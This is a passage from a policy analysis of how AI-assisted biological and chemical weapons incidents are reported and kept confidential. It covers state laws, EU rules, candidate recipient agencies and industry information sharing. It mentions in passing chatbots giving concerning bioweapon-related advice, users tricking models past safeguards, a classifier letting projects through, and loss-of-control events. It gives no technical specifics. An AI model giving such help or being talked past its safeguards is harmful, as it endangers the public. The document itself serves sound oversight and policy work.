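### The conversations that stayed private

The New York Times named companies much more freely in its April investigation. It attributed individual conversations to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and printed their makers' replies. Readers could therefore compare Google's assurance about its newest models with a new study, also mentioned in the article, in which Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological requests. Readers cannot make that kind of comparison from GAO's letters.

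The newspaper was more guarded about the science. Relman asked it to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics for fear of inspiring an attack. Esvelt considered the information in some of his conversations too dangerous to share. To make up for what readers could not see, the newspaper showed the transcripts it had to seven experts in virology and biosecurity.

Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a biological weapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. The companies replied that the conversations lacked enough detail to let someone cause harm. Both sides could be right, since advice too thin for a beginner might still be useful to an expert.

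Readers cannot settle the disagreement without seeing the transcripts, but they know that people outside the companies read the transcripts and that some of those people were worried. The newspaper also gave readers grounds for scepticism by disclosing that it was suing OpenAI over copyright and that Esvelt had worked as a consultant for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The three disclosures compare as follows.

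| Disclosure | Who chose the cases | Links results to named chatbots | Role of outside experts | Main details withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, April | Scientists and reporters | Mostly | Seven read the transcripts | Some pathogen names and the most dangerous exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | The company | Yes, its own | Two read the report in advance | Institutions, countries and techniques |
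| GAO, November | Auditors | No | Several helped check the plans | Specific results and the key to the letters |

Anthropic could use the newspaper's method without publishing any more scientific detail. A few independent biologists could read the five sets of conversations in confidence and say publicly whether they agree with the company's account. This would address the main weakness of its biological chapter, that readers have to trust the company about both the facts and what they mean.

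### Who chooses the cases

Checking the five cases would still not show whether Anthropic had chosen the right ones to report. Anthropic described the cases in its report as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. It did not say how many other biological cases it had investigated or how it had chosen among them.

A company that chooses its own examples can choose ones that support its business. Anthropic's cases support tighter checks on users and longer retention of their data, both of which it already favoured. They also make its most heavily protected models look good, because none of the biological cases involved them. The protections may work, or misuse of those models may be harder to find, and readers cannot tell which from the published cases.

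The charge of selective disclosure has limits, since Anthropic also published unflattering facts, including that a banned operator had returned within days and that its classifier had let several of the projects through. The difference between companies is more troubling, because the public learned of the ChatGPT poison cases from reporters, not from OpenAI. After Anthropic's report appeared, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made a similar complaint about safeguards. "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," he said, according to Common Dreams.

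Outsiders also select what they disclose. The scientists who spoke to The New York Times shared conversations that had alarmed them, and the article gives no count of the requests that chatbots refused. Readers of either account learn that something happened, but not how often.

Anthropic came closest to answering that question with its 30-day search, because the search covered a set period and a defined group of users. But the company did not say how many of the roughly 35 research efforts it found worrying. If it repeated the search every few months with the same definitions and published that number, readers could see whether the problem was growing without learning anything about any particular virus.

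## How reporting laws keep reports confidential

Anthropic decided what to tell the public about its biological cases. When a law requires a company to report, legislators have already decided much of what the public will be told. In California, New York and Illinois, nobody outside government has a right to see any part of a critical safety incident report, and the public may learn of it only through a yearly summary that omits the company's name. European officials must also keep reports confidential, but EU law allows some room to release the harmless parts.

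### A filed report in California

Suppose somebody releases a pathogen in March 2027, more than 50 people fall seriously ill, and a developer discovers that its model gave the attacker expert-level help. The developer reports this to Cal OES, California's emergency services office. A journalist who asks for a copy of the report gets nothing. The California Public Records Act normally requires an agency to remove the protected parts of a document and release the rest, but SB 53 exempts the whole report. It also exempts reports that Cal OES receives from members of the public. According to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the exemption also covers whistleblowers' reports and the summaries that large developers submit about the risks of using their models internally.

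The exemption removes the journalist's right to the report but does not clearly forbid Cal OES from releasing it. Most exemptions in the Public Records Act allow, but do not require, an agency to withhold a document. Cal OES might therefore be able to publish a harmless part of a report. However, SB 53 names only government bodies as possible recipients, and a cautious official would probably share reports only with them.

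A state legislator has no right to the report either. Cal OES or the attorney general "may" pass it on, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The statute does not say how serious a risk has to be to justify withholding the report, so officials could send it despite a serious risk or withhold it because of a slight one. The statute also does not require them to write down their reasons.

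If the attacker still has some of the pathogen, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. That alert may fall outside SB 53's exemption, which covers reports submitted to Cal OES and does not mention what a company tells the police. The journalist probably couldn't get the alert from the police either, because California law separately lets them withhold records of their investigations.

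Cal OES must give extra protection to summaries about companies' internal use of models by limiting access to staff "with a specific need to know the information". This is sensible because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and an assessment could describe dangerous abilities that nobody outside the company knows about.

### The yearly summaries

In its yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise national security, public safety, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and California's list of agency reports showed no filing as of early August 2026. The first summary may contain very little, since Cal OES decided that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold.

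According to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), amendments to the bill proposed in July 2025 would have required the attorney general to "publish" the summaries. The enacted law requires Cal OES to send them to the Legislature and the Governor but does not mention publication. The public will probably see them anyway, because Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page already lists reports on subjects such as earthquake warnings and cybersecurity grants. But Johnson (2025) pointed out that anonymity will prevent readers from learning which models pose a threat.

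New York and Illinois copied most of this arrangement, with some differences in timing and wording.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public request an incident report? | No | No | No |
| First yearly summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Weighing risks before passing a report on | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
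| Access to assessments of internal use | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff authorised to know | Staff with a specific need to know |

The later dates could cause long delays. Companies must start reporting to Illinois in January 2027, and an incident that month might not appear in a summary for almost two years. But unlike California, New York and Illinois also require officials to use their summaries to recommend any changes they think the law needs.

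The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents wider access to incident reports as an improvement on California's law. Under the Senate's text of the act, that access is for officials. The new AI office can share reports with other government bodies at its discretion, but the reports remain exempt from public requests even after they are shared.

New York's exemption for internal-use assessments also seems to contain a drafting error. It refers to assessments under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them to the state is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the Legislature intended, but someone requesting the assessments could argue that it does not cover them.

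In New York, the office may consider regulations that require companies to report or publish more, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. The Legislature would not need to amend the act first. The Illinois General Assembly, by contrast, exempted additional records from public requests, including unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes.

### What companies must publish themselves

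The three states also require large frontier developers to publish on their websites a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a transparency report. Neither document has to describe any particular incident.

A company can redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

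A specific explanation for a redaction helps readers judge what is missing. For example, a company might test whether its new model helps beginners with ten laboratory tasks, find that it helps with two, and delete the names of those two from its transparency report. If it explained that the names would show attackers where the model is most useful, readers would still know the score and what kind of detail was missing. If it wrote only "removed for public safety", readers could not tell whether it had deleted two names or an entire unfavourable result.

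The law gives a company some room to use vaguer wording, because the company can argue that a fuller description would itself be dangerous. Sometimes it would be, for example if it pointed attackers towards one promising technique among many. A separate rule limits the worst abuses by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule if it redacted a bad result so that the rest looked reassuring, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The copy kept for five years would show what the company had removed, if someone with the power to demand that copy did so.

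Cal OES can withhold an incident report by citing the exemption, without giving a comparable explanation. Readers may therefore learn more about what a company deleted from a routine test result than about what the state is withholding after a real attack.

### The European rules

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national regulators and everyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. This requirement is meant to protect, among other things, trade secrets, investigations, legal proceedings, classified information, and public and national security. Article 55 applies the same requirement to information submitted by developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including reports of serious incidents.

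Article 78 also limits what officials collect and keep. They may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deleting a report about a pathogen is a useful precaution against theft. It could also leave later investigators without a record, but companies that signed the Code of Practice have agreed to keep their own records of serious incidents for at least five years.

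European law has no equivalent of California's blanket exemption. A 2001 regulation lets people request documents from the Commission, which must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. A journalist could in principle obtain the date and outcome of an incident while the scientific details stayed secret. This may be difficult in practice, because EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents, such as merger files, are confidential. The Commission could seek the same treatment for AI incident reports.

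The Code of Practice adds a limited duty for signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of the reports they give the AI Office about each model. The duty applies only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The model summaries must describe the results of the risk assessment and the company's safeguards in general terms. Companies can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and, unlike in the American states, they do not have to explain what they removed. The duty does not cover reports of serious incidents, and neither Article 78 nor the Code requires a yearly summary of them.

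### Why anonymity is weak with few companies

The American summaries rely on anonymity to protect companies, but so few companies train frontier models that a little public information may be enough to identify the one behind an incident.

Suppose a state's summary mentions one biological incident, and only five developers, A to E, could have reported it. With no other information, each has a 20% chance of having done so. A reader then remembers that A announced stricter biology filters shortly after the period the summary covers. Assume that a company that had such an incident would make an announcement like this 80% of the time, and any other company 20% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration.

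Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the incident was A's. It divides the probability that A had the incident and made the announcement by the total probability of A making the announcement:

P(A | announcement) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

The other four developers share the remaining 50%, or 12.5% each. If the reader also checks their websites and finds no similar announcement, that is further evidence that the incident was A's. Assuming the companies act independently, the combined observations are 16 times as likely if the incident was A's as if it was any particular rival's. The probability that it was A's rises to 16 / (16 + 4), or 80%.

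The table compares this with an industry of 50 developers.

| What the reader knows | Chance it was A, with 5 developers | Chance it was A, with 50 developers |
|---|---|---|
| One developer had an incident | 20% | 2% |
| A announced stricter filters | 50% | 7.5% |
| A announced stricter filters and nobody else did | 80% | 25% |

The result depends on how unusual the clue is. If companies without an incident announced stricter filters half the time, A's announcement alone would raise the probability that A had the incident only from 20% to about 29%. Readers would also start with unequal probabilities, because a company with a billion users is more likely to have had an incident than one with a million.

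Weak anonymity can also harm innocent companies. Even at 80%, there is a one in five chance that A only improved its filters. A company that expected to be wrongly suspected might delay announcing a safety improvement or make it quietly, and other developers would learn from it more slowly.

New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers registered with them, which will make it easier to guess which developer a report came from. The lists will leave out smaller frontier developers, which must also report incidents, but they will cover the companies with the most customers.

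Anonymity would hardly matter for the attack imagined earlier, because more than 50 people would be seriously ill, the attack would be front-page news, and a prosecutor might well read the attacker's conversations aloud in court. Anonymity would matter more if legislators lowered the threshold to include attempts that never made the news.

Statistical agencies' standard practice is to leave out small numbers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, withholds state and county figures of fewer than ten deaths from its public mortality database. If Cal OES applied the same rule, it would probably have nothing to publish in most years.

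### Whether a blanket exemption is justified

The main argument for the exemption is that it encourages candour. A company that expects its report to become public will have lawyers remove everything useful before sending it. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument about penalties and lawsuits. The argument is somewhat persuasive because current laws require only a few sentences, so officials rely largely on the company's goodwill to learn how a filter failed.

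The argument that confidentiality encourages reporting is weaker when the law compels a company to provide the information. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold from an advocacy group safety reports that a nuclear industry body had volunteered on condition of confidentiality. The court ruled this way partly because disclosure would discourage companies from volunteering information. It saw less danger of this when the government can demand the information anyway, although it accepted that publicity might make compulsory reports less reliable. The Supreme Court has since changed the federal test, and the case never governed state records, but the distinction between voluntary and compulsory reports is still useful.

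The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also makes compulsory reports public. It requires power plants to notify it of certain events and posts most notifications online with the plant's name, but withholds security-sensitive details. Plants still file notifications even though most become public. However, the commission's inspectors at each plant might notice an event that the operator failed to report. A state agency cannot see an AI developer's conversation logs, so it depends more on the developer's honesty.

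People often cite aviation as evidence for keeping incident reports confidential. Pilots can voluntarily report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally agrees not to use the reports to punish them. But NASA then publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. Pilots can stay anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but there are far fewer frontier developers, so they would be easier to identify.

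A more practical argument for the exemption is that public records law is a poor way to decide which biological details are dangerous. A California agency normally has ten days, or 24 in unusual circumstances, to decide whether it must release a document. Without the exemption, Cal OES staff would have to settle in that time the kind of question that divided the specialists who reviewed the bird flu papers. The agency also cannot limit access according to the requester's purpose, so a detail released to a journalist is also available to an attacker.

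This is a good reason to protect the scientific content of a report, but the exemption covers much more than that. Of the four items on California's reporting form, the description and the reasons the event qualifies could contain something dangerous. An attacker probably couldn't use the other two, the date and the answer about internal use. An attacker would also gain little from knowing that Cal OES had received four reports in a quarter, yet the public may have to wait a year for that number.

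The exemption also fits awkwardly with the advice behind the law. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the experts Newsom consulted wanted to prioritise "public-facing transparency requirements". Supporters of the exemption can reply that the same experts described their approach as "trust but verify", and that officials can verify a company's claims in private. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. Confidential reports can provide that evidence to the few officials who read them, but university researchers, who might spot a pattern that a small state office had missed, will have only the summaries.

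So far the exemption has probably concealed very little, because so few events qualify for reporting, but more may soon qualify. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) mentions apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI among its reasons for stronger rules, although the only new reportable events it specifically proposes are losses of control. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations in November, which include expanding incident reporting. If the Legislature adopts them and leaves the exemption as it is, Cal OES could receive dozens of reports a year, many with no weapons information, and release none of them.

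A narrower exemption could cover the description and the reasons but leave public the date, the type of incident and whether it involved internal use. The company's name is a harder case, because publishing it would discourage candour more than releasing any other detail, yet it is also the detail the public most needs to hold the company accountable. Legislators could protect the name for a fixed period, perhaps a year, to give the company time to fix the fault first. Cal OES could release all of these facts without having a biologist check them.

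## Who should receive the reports

The value of a confidential report depends on the few people who read it. Suppose a reviewer at an AI company confirms that a model gave a trained chemist accurate help with making a toxin, and the chemist now claims to have the toxin. Somebody has to find the chemist, judge whether the model's answer works, warn hospitals and check whether other models give the same help, and no single agency can do all of this.

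### What a recipient needs

Kolt and colleagues list four qualities a government recipient should have: information security, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. For weapons incidents, speed is important enough to be a fifth.

- Power to act: the recipient should be able to search a laboratory, protect the public or make a developer repair a safeguard.
- Technical knowledge: judging an incident takes expertise in both the weapon and AI. An accurate answer about a toxin is more worrying if the model will repeat it to anyone who asks.
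- Cleared staff and secure storage: a collection of reports would attract thieves, and an answer about nuclear weapons may contain Restricted Data.
- Speed: somebody must pick up the phone on a Saturday night and know whom to call next.
- Independence: an agency that relies on developers' goodwill may hesitate to criticise them, and one whose head answers to a politician may bury an awkward finding.

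Kolt and colleagues warned in 2024 that governments did not yet combine these qualities and would need considerable time and talent to do so.

### The candidates

Cal OES, California's emergency agency, runs a 24-hour warning centre and coordinates the response to chemical spills and radiation accidents. It could pass on an urgent warning quickly, but it has little expertise in AI and cannot order a developer to change a model. New York's new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already requires those companies to report cyberattacks within 72 hours and is used to inspecting reluctant firms, but it has no role in countering weapons of mass destruction.

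Among federal bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) probably knows the models best. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It cannot compel developers to do anything, so one that dislikes its conclusions can stop cooperating.

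The FBI leads federal investigations of crimes involving weapons of mass destruction and has a specialist coordinator in each field office. It could get a warrant and find the chemist that night, though it would need help to assess the AI model.

The Department of Energy maintains the nuclear arsenal, runs emergency teams for nuclear and radiological incidents, and employs weapons scientists with security clearances at its laboratories. It has also tested Claude for nuclear risks. A 2025 bill that Biometric Update described would have required the department to test advanced models, in some cases in classified settings.

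The Department of Homeland Security works to detect chemical, biological and nuclear threats inside the country, for instance with air monitors in large cities. In 2025 the administration proposed breaking up the department's office that specializes in this work. The Department of Health and Human Services stockpiles vaccines and antidotes. With the Department of Agriculture, it also regulates laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, so it could check whether the chemist's laboratory was allowed to keep the toxin.

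The European AI Office has clearer legal powers over developers than any of these American agencies. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model, and the European Commission can restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the EU market. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models for chemical and biological risks but has no regulatory powers.

The treaty bodies deal mainly with governments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared chemical sites and investigates alleged attacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and keeps a database of lost and stolen radioactive material. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, only a small support unit in Geneva. None of the three could do much about a lone chemist, but the treaties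 are more useful against a state programme. If a company found signs in its logs that a military institute was developing a biological weapon, a government that received the company's report could take it to the UN Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention.

The ratings below are rough judgments and apply only to CBRN incidents that AI companies discover.

| Recipient | Power to act | Technical knowledge | Cleared staff and storage | Speed | Main threat to independence |
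|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong | Governor appoints its director |
| New York's AI office | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Governor appoints the department's head |
| CAISI | Weak | Strong on AI | Partial | Partial | Needs developers' cooperation |
| FBI | Strong | Strong on weapons crimes | Strong | Strong | President can dismiss its director |
| Department of Energy | Partial | Strong on nuclear weapons | Strong | Strong | Works closely with developers |
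| Department of Homeland Security | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | President can dismiss its secretary |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Partial | Strong on biology | Partial | Strong | President can dismiss its secretary |
| European AI Office | Strong | Strong on AI | Partial | Partial | Trade disputes with Washington |
| UK AI Security Institute | Weak | Strong on AI | Strong | Partial | Needs developers' cooperation |
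| OPCW | Weak | Strong on chemistry | Partial | Partial | Member states control its budget |
| IAEA | Weak | Strong on nuclear material | Partial | Strong | Member states control its budget |
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Member states control its budget |

The agencies that can act quickly against a person mostly don't understand the models. The FBI is the obvious first agency to call about the chemist, but CAISI could judge much better whether the model's answer shows a new and dangerous ability.

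### Three proposals for organising the recipients

In April 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed dividing the information by recipient. The government would receive everything a developer reported and know which company had reported it. Different agencies could receive different parts. For example, a biosecurity agency might get a report on a pathogen that other agencies did not. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, in some cases without the company's name. The experts would also advise the government on what to ask for.

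Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. This rule rewards participation, but it might exclude the companies that most need a warning. A small developer with weak safeguards and no investigators would have little to contribute, and the chemist could move to its model.

The scheme would also spread sensitive information quite widely. In biology, rival companies and outside experts could receive test results showing whether a model can help someone acquire or make a controlled pathogen. The paper notes that recipients might misuse such reports or thieves might intercept them, and calls for strong security. A rival could often test its own safeguards without knowing exactly which pathogens another company's model can help with.

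In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed their system for warning defenders before the public. They divided the work among three groups:

1. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, discover that a model has a dangerous ability and report it.
2. A coordinator inside the government examines the reports and forwards the important ones.
3. Defenders, in working groups with a lead agency for each type of risk, decide what to do. They could include AI companies and the firms that rent out computing power.

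Congress would appoint the coordinator, and either Congress or the president would choose the lead agencies. O'Brien and colleagues thought this necessary because nobody was clearly responsible for some of the risks. They also wanted a shared vocabulary for sorting reports by urgency. Experts they interviewed repeatedly complained that existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Vague definitions may lead companies to report too much to avoid penalties. They cite the American clearing house for child abuse reports, which has had trouble managing its caseload.

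This system suits a discovery about a model better than an emergency involving a person. If a test showed that a model could guide beginners through a difficult step, a coordinator would have days to find the right specialists. In an emergency, the chemist might act before the coordinator had finished reading the report. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this by describing the system as a minimum that other channels can supplement.

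The most demanding proposal came in March 2025 from Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Ortega, of the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, would put a single government agency in charge from the first notice to the final repair:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat.
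2. After release, the developer must report "any event which weakens a claim" in that case, within 24 hours of discovering it.
3. The agency coordinates an emergency response if one is necessary.
4. Once the danger has passed, the agency can investigate the cause, with access to documents and to the model itself.
5. The agency can then order every relevant developer, not only the one that reported, to improve its safeguards.

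The second step largely solves the problem of near misses. If a developer has claimed that its model cannot help anyone make a toxin, the chemist's conversation disproves the claim, and the developer must report the conversation although nobody has been hurt. A request that the filter blocks is consistent with the claim, so it needs no report. Ortega compares this with nuclear power, where a utility in 2024 had to report that a backup containment building did not work for eight hours, even though nothing suggested the reactor would melt down.

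Whether a developer must report an incident would depend largely on what it claims about its model. If it claims only that the model cannot help beginners, helping a trained chemist would not weaken that claim. Anthropic might not have had to report its five biological cases under such a claim, because all of them involved scientists. Ortega acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency could review their claims before release and insist on broad ones. The agency would then need enough expertise to know what a developer had left out.

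Ortega does not name the agency. The regime covers only models a company has released to the public, so it might have missed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test.

No government has adopted any of these proposals as a whole. O'Brien and colleagues based their proposal partly on a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a narrower successor, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. The order directed the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency and other bodies to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats. The clearinghouse resembles the coordinator O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but it covers hacking rather than biology or chemistry.

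The order also asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and models qualify based on their cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing budgets, and that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

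### Who would receive reports under the bills in Congress

Almost every recent bill in Congress would send incident reports to the Commerce Department, though none had become law as of early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most ambitious: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in Commerce with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast companies develop their models.

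The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, has the most detailed reporting rules. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports as well.

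Unlike the state laws, this version would require reports of stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. But for weapons it follows the state laws and requires a report only once a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm, so the under secretary would probably not hear about the chemist. The law enforcement rule would not help either because, like California's 24-hour rule, it applies only after a critical safety incident.

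The secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary, which weakens the office's independence. The department both promotes and regulates American business, so a secretary might not welcome findings that embarrass a leading exporter. Giving reports to state attorneys general partly corrects for this, since most are elected and none works for the president.

A narrower bill deals better with near misses. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the secretary of commerce, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* reports that developers would have seven days and could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a new violation. The bill would protect the reports from public disclosure.

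The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) includes events in which only luck, such as a third party's actions or the user's lack of ability or intent, prevented serious harm. That seems to cover a plot that the police stop, and perhaps some of the ChatGPT poison cases, in which users got usable answers and apparently did nothing with them. The definition leaves out harm that the developer's own safeguards prevented, so companies would not have to report every blocked question. Of all the definitions in force or before Congress, this one probably fits weapons incidents best, although seven days is too slow for the chemist.

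Moran, a Texas Republican, hoped a separate reporting bill would attract bipartisan support more easily than a comprehensive one, according to PYMNTS. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a broader draft from earlier that June, would also have sent reports to the Commerce Department.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another bill, from Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill would also require incident reports and the preservation of forensic records. If Congress passed it along with one of the Commerce bills, Commerce would receive most reports but only Homeland Security could order an emergency shutdown, so the two departments would need a fast way to share information.

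The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, so the choice of Commerce is not final.

In *Message Incoming*, an older proposal, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) made the best argument for a recipient that does not punish anyone. They suggested a voluntary reporting hub at NIST, costing $10 million to $25 million a year. They preferred NIST to the federal cybersecurity agency because NIST works closely with companies without regulating them, and because they doubted that the cybersecurity agency had the expertise to handle CBRN threats. The hub's staff would follow up credible reports and could share them with the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense.

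This reasoning is persuasive for near misses that companies report voluntarily. It is less persuasive for compulsory reports, because the government needs a body that can punish companies for failing to report. If CAISI became a regulator, companies might share less with it in confidence than they do now. Congress could keep voluntary reporting separate from enforcement, as in aviation, where voluntary reports go to NASA rather than to the regulator.

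### What the companies tell each other

Companies do not need an Act of Congress to warn each other. The members of the Frontier Model Forum that signed its March 2025 agreement are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let people defeat a model's safeguards or make it malfunction.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might be responsible.
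- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a CBRN weapon.

Members can use the information they receive only for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards or designing better tests. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to protect members' trade secrets and avoid breaking competition law.

These categories would probably cover much of what the chemist's case revealed. If the chemist had tricked the model into answering, the trick would be a vulnerability, and the quality of the answer might reveal a capability of concern. The chemist's name may be what other companies need most, but it is harder to classify, because someone who gets answers by asking directly has not obviously manipulated the model or gained unauthorised access to it.

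According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of techniques for defeating safeguards. The Forum had used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. By May it was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It has not said how many warnings members exchanged, how many concerned CBRN weapons, or whether any warning stopped a particular user.

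Some of this silence is reasonable, but a yearly count of warnings in each category would show whether members use the system. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that he had joined the Forum because the public and policymakers would need credible information from industry about AI risks. A yearly count would provide a little of that information.

A more serious limitation is that xAI and the leading Chinese developers have not signed the agreement, so a user banned by all six members could turn to a model from one of those companies. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies first, and is also exploring channels to governments. It said in slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its members cannot search a laboratory, so their agreement cannot replace a report to the police.

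Fear of competition law may also limit what rival developers tell each other. A bill announced in July (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) would make it easier for them to share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour.

### One recipient or several

A single recipient is easier to find. A reviewer with an urgent case should not have to work out which of six agencies handles toxins. One office that reads every report can also notice that three companies have banned what looks like the same customer. If those reports went to three different agencies, each might treat its own as an isolated case.

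But a single office can misjudge a report, lack the right specialist or come under pressure to ignore it. Sending the report to more agencies makes these failures less likely but leaks more likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each agency has a 30% chance of missing a report's importance and a 2% chance a year of leaking it. If n agencies receive the report and act independently, the chance that all of them miss its importance is 0.3^n, and the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98^n.

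| Agencies with the full report | Chance that all miss its importance | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 50 | Almost zero | 64% |

Adding a second reader helps most, reducing the chance of a missed warning by 21 percentage points while increasing the chance of a leak by only two. Adding a fifth reader increases the chance of a leak by about as much but reduces the chance of a missed warning by only about half a percentage point. The real benefit of extra readers is smaller than the table shows, because agencies share blind spots and each may assume that another is dealing with the problem.

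The last row is relevant to the FRONTIER Act because if all 50 state attorneys general chose to receive full reports, the risk of leaking a report that described a working method could become hard to accept. The July version of the bill would let the under secretary write rules for sending the reports securely, but secure delivery does not protect a report after it arrives.

For CBRN incidents, it would probably be best for one office to receive every report and be legally required to bring in a second agency quickly. That agency would be the Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological cases, Health and Human Services for biological ones, and the FBI for chemical ones. If a person seemed dangerous, the company should call the FBI directly and tell the central office afterwards. The law should name the FBI so that the company doesn't have to decide which authority is suitable, as it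 must under California's 24-hour rule.

Sending reports to a second federal agency offers little protection against political pressure, because both agencies answer to the same president. A state agency or a few state attorneys general could provide that protection without seeing the scientific details. They would need to know only that a company had reported an incident, what kind it was and when the federal office received the report. They could then ask the federal office for an explanation if it seemed to have done nothing.

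### Passing state reports to Washington and abroad

At present, states collect the compulsory reports, although the federal government has most of the expertise and power needed to act on them. Arnold and Llerena argue that this wastes much of the effort put into reporting. Once a company has written a report, sharing it with another official who can keep it confidential takes little extra work. They think states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle threats to national security, and that the federal government will take over in a crisis anyway.

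The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The episode supports Arnold and Llerena's claim about who holds the power, and shows why a company might worry about its reports reaching the federal government. The government could use a candid account of a failed safeguard as grounds for suspending a model. Sometimes that would be the right response, but a company that expected it might write as little as the law allows.

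Cal OES can already send incident reports to Washington. Arnold and Llerena are particularly critical of state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. These assessments may contain the earliest signs of a dangerous ability, but they are much less useful if they are, as Arnold and Llerena put it, "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". The restrictions protect sensitive information, but a list of federal officials entitled to read the assessments could do that too.

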